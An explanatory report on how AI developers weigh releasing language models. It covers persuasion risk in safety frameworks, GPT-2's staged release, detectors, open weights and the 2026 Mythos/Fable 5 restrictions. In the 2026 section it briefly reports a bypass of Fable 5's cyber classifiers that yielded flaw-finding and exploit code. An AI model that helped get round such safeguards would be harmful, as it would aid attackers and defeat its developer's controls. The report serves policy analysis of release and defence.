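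Akbulut and colleagues also counted any change of mind in the intended direction, including changes that followed honest argument. They suggest that people may have followed the investment advice partly because they could ask questions and understand the funds better. So a high score could mean that the model explains things well. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images next.

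### Persuasion in the companies' rules

The companies have disagreed about whether persuasion should be among the risks that can stop a release. OpenAI was the first to include it, in the 2023 version of its framework, which also tracked cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models acting on their own. The framework rated each risk from low to critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower after accounting for safeguards. Cheng and You note that GPT-4o's rating for persuasion was medium.

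In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm. That harm must be new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning, continued to investigate influence operations, and supported state laws on labelling where content comes from.

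OpenAI also dropped the ratings "low" and "medium" because they had not affected how it carried out the framework. GPT-4o's medium rating apparently made little practical difference.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI more harshly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that it had considered only mundane and reversible kinds of persuasion and that future models would go beyond them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of models after fine-tuning, or further training. His objection matters for persuasion because Hackenburg and colleagues found that differences in post-training could affect persuasiveness more than large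 differences in model size.

The experiments partly support OpenAI. None of them comes close to showing deaths or damage on the scale the company requires, and most of the change in opinion faded within months. But a temporary change of opinion can still affect a decision that cannot be undone, such as a vote cast before the effect fades.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, and the April 2026 version keeps it, labelled "exploratory". The company recommends the same protection against theft of the weights as for its thresholds on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It argues against costlier measures because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has other defences. The 2026 version also introduced lower warning levels for risks that are significant but not severe, though it set none for manipulation.

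A model that reached the threshold might still not need strong safeguards, because the framework lets the company consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker protections. If they do, its own release would add little risk. This could often be true of persuasion, since small open-weight models already write persuasive messages. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the update an improvement but criticised it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

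European rules give developers another reason to test. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A voluntary 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk they should assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it still has to consider the risk it removed from its own framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons as the three dangerous abilities the company assessed.

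### A threshold for harm spread thinly

A threshold suits dangers in which a single success is a disaster, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. With persuasion, most of the harm may come from small effects on many people. If a chatbot talked 100 million people into wasting $20 each, they would lose $2 billion, far below a threshold of "hundreds of billions". A dollar figure also doesn't measure the harm of swinging an election.

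Tests before release also leave out how many people a model will reach. A mildly persuasive model with 100 million users could pass them all and still change opinion more in total than a highly persuasive one with 10,000. Developers can only guess at the number of users before release, and it depends partly on the release decision. They could set a lower threshold for models they expect to be popular, or test again as the audience grows.

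The high-stakes part of the definition is just as hard to test. Researchers cannot ethically trick people into ruinous decisions, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements, imaginary investments and bonuses of a few pounds. People may guard their savings more carefully than a £3 bonus, or they may be easier to manipulate when the stakes are real and they are frightened. No ethical experiment can measure this directly, so whoever sets the threshold has to guess.

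## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had no capability threshold to apply to GPT-2 in February 2019, so it decided how to publish the model largely by judgement. Over nine months it released four versions with different numbers of parameters.

| Date in 2019 | Size released | Published alongside it | Larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text | Withheld |
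| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each setting | Shared with chosen partners |
| August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing models | Full model shared with four research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector | None left |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and many articles from the time use those figures.

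OpenAI did not plan all four steps at the start. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it adopted staged release in May. By then it had concluded that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. In August OpenAI expected to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change that. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from.

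### The phrase "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. The common claim that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release comes from headlines such as Wired's "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public".

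According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI later explained that it was unsure whether the model was safe, and had not meant to give journalists the impression that it knew the model was dangerous. It was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, called the headline overwrought. Still, a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse can expect reporters to simplify its reasons in roughly this way.

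Critics blamed OpenAI for the coverage. The company had briefed selected journalists on condition that they all published at the same time. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher Gardner knew of had. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was worried about impersonation and fabricated news.

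Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, wrote in a blog post that both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI's staff could have been sincerely worried and still have planned the publicity. But Lipton thought a discussion of misuse should start from the underlying social problems, not from a publicity campaign. A communication researcher at Northwestern University replied in the comments that the coverage had been useful. The researcher had followed machine learning since the 1980s but had not known that programs could now write long, coherent passages.

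### How specific the danger was

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made the fullest case for publication in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but a doctored photograph loses most of its power once people know photographs can be faked. Stalin could erase rivals from pictures because few people suspected it. In Zhang's view, Photoshop has been available for decades without much damage to society because everybody has heard of it. Zhang argued that publishing GPT-2 would spread the same kind of awareness.

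The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a direct reply, argued that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The comparison with Photoshop has another weakness. Someone who knows that photographs can be faked can refuse to accept one as proof, but a legislator who knows that programs can write letters still has to decide which letters came from voters.

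Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous. OpenAI had picked its best samples by hand, and the best-known one, about unicorns that speak English, opened so oddly that later nonsense would not stand out. Even this sample contradicted itself, giving the unicorns a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. One of GPT-2's developers then told Zhang that the essay had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked, which somewhat weakened Zhang's point about hand-picking.

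Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. His joke implied that GPT-2's risk should be judged by how much it added to the fake news people already produced. But a person writes one post at a time, whereas OpenAI said it was concerned about deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale".

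OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 listed misuses such as fake news and spam, but OpenAI never said how much of this text the model would add. The announcement did not estimate who would attempt these misuses or how much the model would help them. It also did not say what defenders would need before the full model could be released, so nobody could tell when the delay had served its purpose. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought that judging such risks required people from several fields who knew the history of each. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Howard made the case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

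Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. OpenAI applied this reasoning in its August statement. If people had misused the 774-million-parameter model, it could still have kept the full one private. In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe of McGill University asked whether researchers should wait until their work had hurt someone before deciding how to handle research with harmful side effects.

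The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially dangerous deceptive technologies if OpenAI committed to a release date. OpenAI named no date in February, but it released the full-size model within nine months.

### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

Keeping a model private achieves little if others can build it. Lipton called GPT-2 good but ordinary research, the kind of advance any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had expected this and only wanted to buy time. Lipton replied that OpenAI had attempted an answer, but not a convincing one.

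Connor Leahy, then a student, tried to replicate GPT-2 that spring. Google lent the computing power through a programme for researchers, and Leahy spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the rest. Leahy then announced a plan to publish the model on 1 July, explained the reasons at length and invited people to argue against them.

The copy turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in real text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

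$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Leahy's *Addendum* gives these results on three standard collections of text:

| Text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but different training settings made the copy weaker. Leahy doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

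Before the planned date, Leahy decided not to publish. An hour's friendly conversation with OpenAI's staff had left the question open, but a later one with Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, settled it. Leahy came to think that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2. Someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and researchers needed to be able to delay a release over safety worries without ridicule. Otherwise, pressure to publish first would make everyone less careful. Leahy thought it was easier to establish the habit of delaying with a model that could do little damage.

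Zhang feared the same precedent. If other laboratories followed OpenAI, researchers would lose the freedom to check and build on one another's work, which had helped the field advance so fast. Some did follow, at least for a while. The company Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, the same size as the largest GPT-2 then available.

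The second attempt to replicate GPT-2 succeeded. After OpenAI's August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy with perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did the work. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google had again supplied it. They reported that they had tried several times to ask OpenAI about details, without success.

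The students said they published because many others could do the same and because large language models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text. They had adapted their code from Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news generator, and hardly changed its settings. Leahy had fallen far short on similar hardware, so OpenAI probably slowed people down by withholding its training code, until another group published code that did nearly the same job.

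Lipton was right that other teams had the skill to replicate GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, yet none had released a full-size copy. But OpenAI's delay kept a full-size model from the public for at least six months, because those teams all held back too. Such restraint is fragile. If six groups each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a model private, and decide independently, the chance that all six do so is only 53 per cent.

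### What the nine months produced

OpenAI used part of the delay for research with outside partners. At Cornell, Kreps and colleagues ran experiments on whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. The University of Oregon designed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still worked after further training had changed GPT-2's style. Solaiman and colleagues published some of the early results in the first version of their report in August, and released an updated version in November.

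The Middlebury Institute of International Studies produced the clearest evidence of possible misuse. Its researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and each version generated propaganda for its ideology. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but did not show that any had done so. Detectors were poor at identifying the output, although they could still give an expert reason to suspect that someone was using a model.

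Giving partners access to the model partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had shut researchers out, but OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Researchers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. Solaiman notes that thorough research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so even willing partners may need more time than a developer allows.

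OpenAI's research showed how hard it would be to defend against misuse by detecting generated text. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November, its new detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which was still too low to rely on alone.

The gap between 95 and 99.9 per cent accuracy matters more than it seems because, as with peer reviews, false accusations make up a larger share of all accusations when machine-written text is rare. If 1 per cent of a platform's articles were machine-written, a detector that correctly classified 95 per cent of both human-written and machine-written articles would be wrong in 84 per cent of its accusations. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would be wrong in 9 per cent of them.

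OpenAI published the detector even though propagandists could use it to test their own articles. OpenAI recommended combining such tools with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

### Grover as its own detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Grover, made the strongest argument that secrecy could weaken defence. It also described the threat more precisely than OpenAI had. An adversary wants fake articles that are viral or persuasive and that pass as real. A verifier, such as a social media platform, has unlimited real news but only a few of that adversary's fake articles, collected from accounts it has already closed.

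Grover was trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Given a headline, a date and the name of a newspaper, it could generate a matching article, and then make up an author or improve the headline. The largest version had as many parameters as the full GPT-2. Collecting the data cost $10,000, and training that version took two weeks and cost about $25,000, which many organisations could afford.

Zellers and colleagues trained several models as detectors on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 Grover-written articles, then tested them on new ones. Half the test articles were machine-written, so guessing would score 50 per cent. BERT, in the last row, is a Google model that learned by filling in missing words.

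| Detector | Accuracy on Grover 1.5B | On Grover 355M | On Grover 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Grover 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| BERT-Large, 340M | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that developers should therefore release strong generators. One likely reason lies in how the program picks words. Left to choose freely, it sometimes picks a very unlikely word, and its text drifts further and further from human writing. Developers therefore often let it choose only from the likeliest words, those that together account for a share *p* of the probability. People do not respect that limit. If the model's probabilities match human habits, a person will write *n* tokens without once using an excluded word with a probability of about

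$$p^n$$

With *p* at 0.96, the chance that a human-written text contains no excluded words is 1.7 per cent for 100 tokens and about one in 700 million for 500, so a long article with none is almost certainly machine-written. The best detector is the one that can tell where the cut-off fell, and a copy of the generator can do this because it computes the same probabilities.

These results are weaker evidence for publishing a generator than the slogan suggests, because detectors built from other models also worked well. Zellers and colleagues' Grover detector, though trained on Grover's articles, was 96 per cent accurate on news written by the full GPT-2. OpenAI built its own detector from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with at most 355 million parameters, and it was about 95 per cent accurate on output from a GPT-2 more than four times that size.

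A large supply of example text may matter more to defenders than the model's weights. Grover's accuracy at detecting its own text rose to as much as 98 per cent when it had more examples. A developer can publish examples without the weights, as OpenAI did in May with its sample texts. Publishing the weights also lets defenders retrain the model as a propagandist might and practise on the results, but it lets propagandists retrain the model too.

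One test of Grover gives some support to staged release. When a detector was trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover model, it did little better than guessing. Adding articles from the next size down raised its accuracy to around 78 per cent. Defenders who get a smaller model first can therefore begin, but not finish, building a detector before the larger one is released.

Zellers and colleagues first withheld the larger versions of Grover and later gave the models to researchers. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that developers could submit a smaller model for inspection and let reviewers vote on whether to publish the rest. Zellers acknowledged that the idea had problems. A vote would take the decision away from the developer, but it would not bind anyone who built a copy.

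### Judging the delay by its outcome

OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but no sign that anyone had used it that way. The public did not yet have the full model, and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for only about three months, so the statement is weak evidence for the claim, which many people have since made, that GPT-2 proved the fears were exaggerated.

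OpenAI also had little chance of noticing misuse. People ran the published models on their own computers, where the company could not see the output, and detectors missed some of the text that appeared in public. If ten groups used GPT-2 for propaganda and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance that all ten would go unnoticed would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being noticed, that figure would fall to about 0.1 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

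The years after November 2019 are more informative because anyone could download the full model. The influence operations that companies later exposed mostly used newer models. Cabanac and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had been used in abstracts in an Elsevier journal, but they could not rule out translation software. Small or careful misuse could still have gone unnoticed, but enough GPT-2 propaganda to change public debate would probably have left more evidence. GPT-2 itself therefore seems to have done little harm.

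The apparent lack of GPT-2 propaganda after the full release in November 2019 is more likely due to low demand than to better defences. Defences had improved by then, but OpenAI itself considered its detector inadequate, and there is no record of the detector stopping a campaign. GPT-2 was also hard to use for propaganda, because OpenAI had needed several attempts to get a good sample and the model could only continue a text, not follow instructions. If few people wanted to use it for this purpose, the delay probably prevented little, since a propagandist would have faced the same difficulties in February as in November. But this is an inference from what happened after the release.

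A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives, as with insurance on a house that does not burn down. Let *C* be the cost of the delay, *H* the harm if the model is dangerous and *s* the share of that harm that the delay would prevent. Waiting is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above

$$\frac{C}{sH}$$

Suppose a delay would cost researchers $1 million and, if the model turned out to be dangerous, prevent $100 million of harm. The delay is justified if the chance of that harm is at least 1 per cent. If other groups' copies of the model mean that the delay would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the chance has to be at least 10 per cent. This is why the argument about replication mattered so much, and why OpenAI weakened its case by never describing the harm well enough for anybody to estimate its size.

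GPT-2's record is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do. A system that follows instructions and writes usable drafts most of the time removes the obstacles that made GPT-2 unattractive to propagandists. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still go bankrupt by being wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, compared with the $50,000 of computing that the Brown students had needed in 2019.

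## Restricted and open release after GPT-2

In June 2020, OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-2's successor, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, as a paid service without releasing the weights. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that most companies then stopped withholding language models and instead released them after testing and adding safeguards. Some also published the weights, and a set that Meta had meant only for researchers leaked. These cases give some idea of how long different restrictions last and what people do with the models, although the models differed in ability as well as in how they were released.

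### GPT-3 as a monitored service

OpenAI gave three reasons for running GPT-3 as a service. Customers' payments would fund research, few outsiders had the computers to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending access. Developers joined a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed each app built on the model before it went live. The company dropped the waiting list in November 2021, after 17 months.

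These checks covered OpenAI's direct customers but not everyone who used those customers' apps. In autumn 2020 an account posted GPT-3's answers on the Reddit forum AskReddit for about a week, sometimes one a minute, until the blogger Philip Winston noticed. The operator had taken the text from Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. The app's developer then blocked the account.

In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. It had worried most about influence operations, but the cases it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role play. Such spam is easy to recognise, but propaganda often reads like ordinary news, so OpenAI may have missed it. For example, a stray note revealed that the fake news site DC Weekly had used GPT-3 in 2023.

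Keeping GPT-3's weights private worked for longer than it had with GPT-2. The first freely downloadable model of about the same size, BLOOM, came out in July 2022, more than two years after GPT-3. The main obstacle was money. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, far more than the Brown students had needed to copy GPT-2.

### Galactica's demonstration and LLaMA's leak

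In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works. Meta published the weights and opened a web page where anyone could ask the model for a literature review or an encyclopedia article. Users soon got it to write a history of bears in space and to cite invented papers under real researchers' names. Meta closed the page within three days but left the weights available.

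Closing Galactica's page stopped casual users, but anyone with some technical skill, including paper mills, could still use the model. Most of the recorded misuse came from critics trying to show how badly the model could go wrong. ChatGPT appeared 13 days after the page closed, and it also invented references. Fabricated references in biomedical papers began to rise steeply in 2024, so closing the page did not prevent that harm.

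Meta was more careful three months later, in February 2023, when it announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already saved them. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The public could now download a model comparable to one that OpenAI had kept private for almost three years.

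Others quickly made LLaMA easier to use. Ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University announced that they had trained the smallest version to follow instructions, which GPT-2 could not do. They had got the weights from Meta and spent less than $600 on the training.

There is little public evidence that people have used the leaked files to write propaganda. Two US senators complained to Meta in a June 2023 letter about the danger of spam, fraud and harassment, but the letter dealt mostly with potential harms.

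### Open weights become ordinary

In July 2023 Meta deliberately published Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. Its licence forbids using the model for disinformation, but a propagandist who uses false names has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Mistral, DeepSeek and other companies also published strong models. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It first trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to see what an attacker could achieve. It ran no similar test for persuasion, which it had removed from its Preparedness Framework four months earlier.

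The best evidence that propagandists use open-weight models comes from French-language sites linked to Storm-1516, which investigators suspected of using altered versions of Llama 3. Far more known cases involve hosted models, but only hosted models leave records that a developer can search, so the difference is weak evidence of which kind propagandists prefer.

### Three ways to think about a release

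Toby Shevlane set out the reasoning behind services like GPT-3's in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, people use a model through an arrangement the developer controls and never hold a copy. The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, for example by vetting customers or filtering requests. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering or copying the model, which would let them escape the use controls. Meta vetted the researchers who received LLaMA but had no technical means of stopping them from sharing the files.

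Solaiman describes release as a gradient from closed to open. Developers lose control over a model as they open it, but closing it keeps most outsiders from examining it and leaves a small group to decide what counts as acceptable use. Solaiman also points out that a developer can release some parts of a system and withhold others. Meta, for example, published Llama 2's weights but kept its training data private.

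The gradient sorts release options but gives no rule for choosing among them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open releases by their marginal risk and set out six steps for doing so. Most of the earlier misuse studies they checked had left out some of these steps, so the evidence could not establish how much risk open models added.

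### A new open model and a propaganda campaign

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that writes usable political posts 90 per cent of the time, while the best existing open model manages 70 per cent. The six steps might go like this:

1. Identify the threat. A small group plans to run the model on its own computers and post under invented names before a regional election.
2. Assess the existing risk. The group could already hire writers, use a commercial chatbot until it was caught, or run an older open model.
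3. Assess the existing defences. Platforms close accounts that act together, and most people ignore political posts from strangers.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The new model would lower the group's costs, and it might also write more persuasively.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. Platforms that look for coordinated accounts could continue as before, but moderators who rely on clumsy wording would lose a clue.
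6. State the uncertainties. The shares of usable posts are guesses, and nobody knows how many groups would start campaigning because of a lower price.

The fourth step depends heavily on what the new model replaces. In the earlier example based on Musser's work, a human-written post costs 36 cents, and a machine draft costs 7 cents to generate and check. If 90 per cent of the drafts are usable, each finished post costs about 7.8 cents.

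| What the group would otherwise use | Cost per usable post | Saved by the new model over 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 36 cents | $2.8 million |
| An open model with 70% usable drafts | 10 cents | $220,000 |
| An open model with 25% usable drafts | 28 cents | $2 million |

The first row is wrong for this release, because the group could already have used an older model. The second row is a better estimate for English. The third could apply to a language that existing open models write badly, where releasing the model would add almost as much risk as if no open model existed. A developer who measured the added risk only in English would miss the higher risk in that language.

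A more persuasive model would probably help the group little if the group only published posts, since even small open models already write persuasive ones. In conversation, however, training a model to persuade can make even a small one more persuasive. The developer should therefore test the model both as it is and after such training, since anybody with the weights can retrain it.

The developer could also compare the new model with the tools available in a fixed earlier year. This would show the full drop in the cost of a post, from 36 cents to 8 cents, even if this release had caused little of it.

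### The return of restriction in 2026

Anthropic brought back the practice of withholding a model from the public in April 2026, and the US government soon became involved.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme |
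| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-5.6 to the public |

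Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to repair such flaws before attackers had similar models.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough for a general release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. With Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers flag requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means copying the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the flagged requests, and reported that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 was for approved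 defenders and came without the cyber safeguards.

The government's order came three days after the release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This was an argument about marginal risk, namely that the bypass had given users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

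The company also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to propose a way to score such bypasses. The four criteria are how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can learn the technique.

OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve customers one by one during a preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the government's role more mildly, saying that the company had shared the participants' names with the government. After further tests, the Commerce Department cleared a wide release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad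 GPT-5.6 rollout*. The public got access 13 days after the preview began.

Both companies later offered different versions of their models to different users. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. That month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had slowed the release to run more safety tests. OpenAI then gave Astra to selected organisations and promised it to paying users within days, but reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

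None of these restrictions was chiefly about persuasion. Anthropic's classifiers covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation, and OpenAI's covered cyberattacks and biology. The request about GPT-5.6 came out of talks with the government's cyber and science offices. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases its threshold for early government testing on "advanced cyber capabilities". A request for a thousand different letters opposing a new railway falls outside all of these categories.

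### Time for defenders and the power to withdraw

Supporters of the restrictions argue mainly that they give defenders time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but found the danger credible and the extra time a reasonable trade-off. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the slowest part of the work.

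How long a restriction helps depends on rival developers. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. After only 80 days, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. But OpenAI also limited access and added safeguards, so defenders kept some of their advantage after Anthropic had lost its lead. The staged release of GPT-2 had also depended on other developers' restraint.

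Open models could end that advantage, because nobody can make their users accept safeguards. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, cites fears that open models could match Mythos within six months. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that the security company Aisle had already reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because reproducing a published example is easier than finding a flaw without knowing that one exists.

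The other main advantage of keeping a model's weights private is being able to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. The episode also worried critics of government control. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

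### Who keeps the gate

Critics object to both companies and governments as gatekeepers. Schneier on Security argues that a private company should not decide alone which parts of the world's infrastructure get protection first. About 50 organisations, however well chosen, cannot replace the knowledge of specialists in medical devices or factory control systems. An attacker with that knowledge might find flaws that Anthropic's partners would never look for.

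Limited access also makes it harder to check a company's claims about how dangerous its model is. Anthropic published impressive examples of flaws its model had found, and reported that security contractors agreed with 89 per cent of the severity ratings they reviewed. It did not publish how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. If the model raised 100 false alarms for every real flaw, skilled people would still have to do most of the work, and the model would be less dangerous than the examples suggest.

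A company may have other reasons to withhold a model. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* finds the company's warning credible but suggests that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview widely, and that holding it back would make it harder for rivals to learn from it. A company can have these motives and still be honestly concerned, so they do not settle whether the restriction was justified.

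Fable 5 gave critics a clearer reason for distrust. Anthropic had made the model give weaker help with building advanced language models and did not tell the users affected, although it disclosed the practice in a technical document. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in favour of open models from the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the policy misled users and looked like a way to protect the company's lead. Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with visible ones within days, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

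When a release needs government approval, officials decide instead of the company, and they may be no more open about how they decide. The June order describes a voluntary scheme with up to 30 days of early access and states that it creates no licensing requirement, but OpenAI's preview depended on a government-approved list of customers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour one company over another. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

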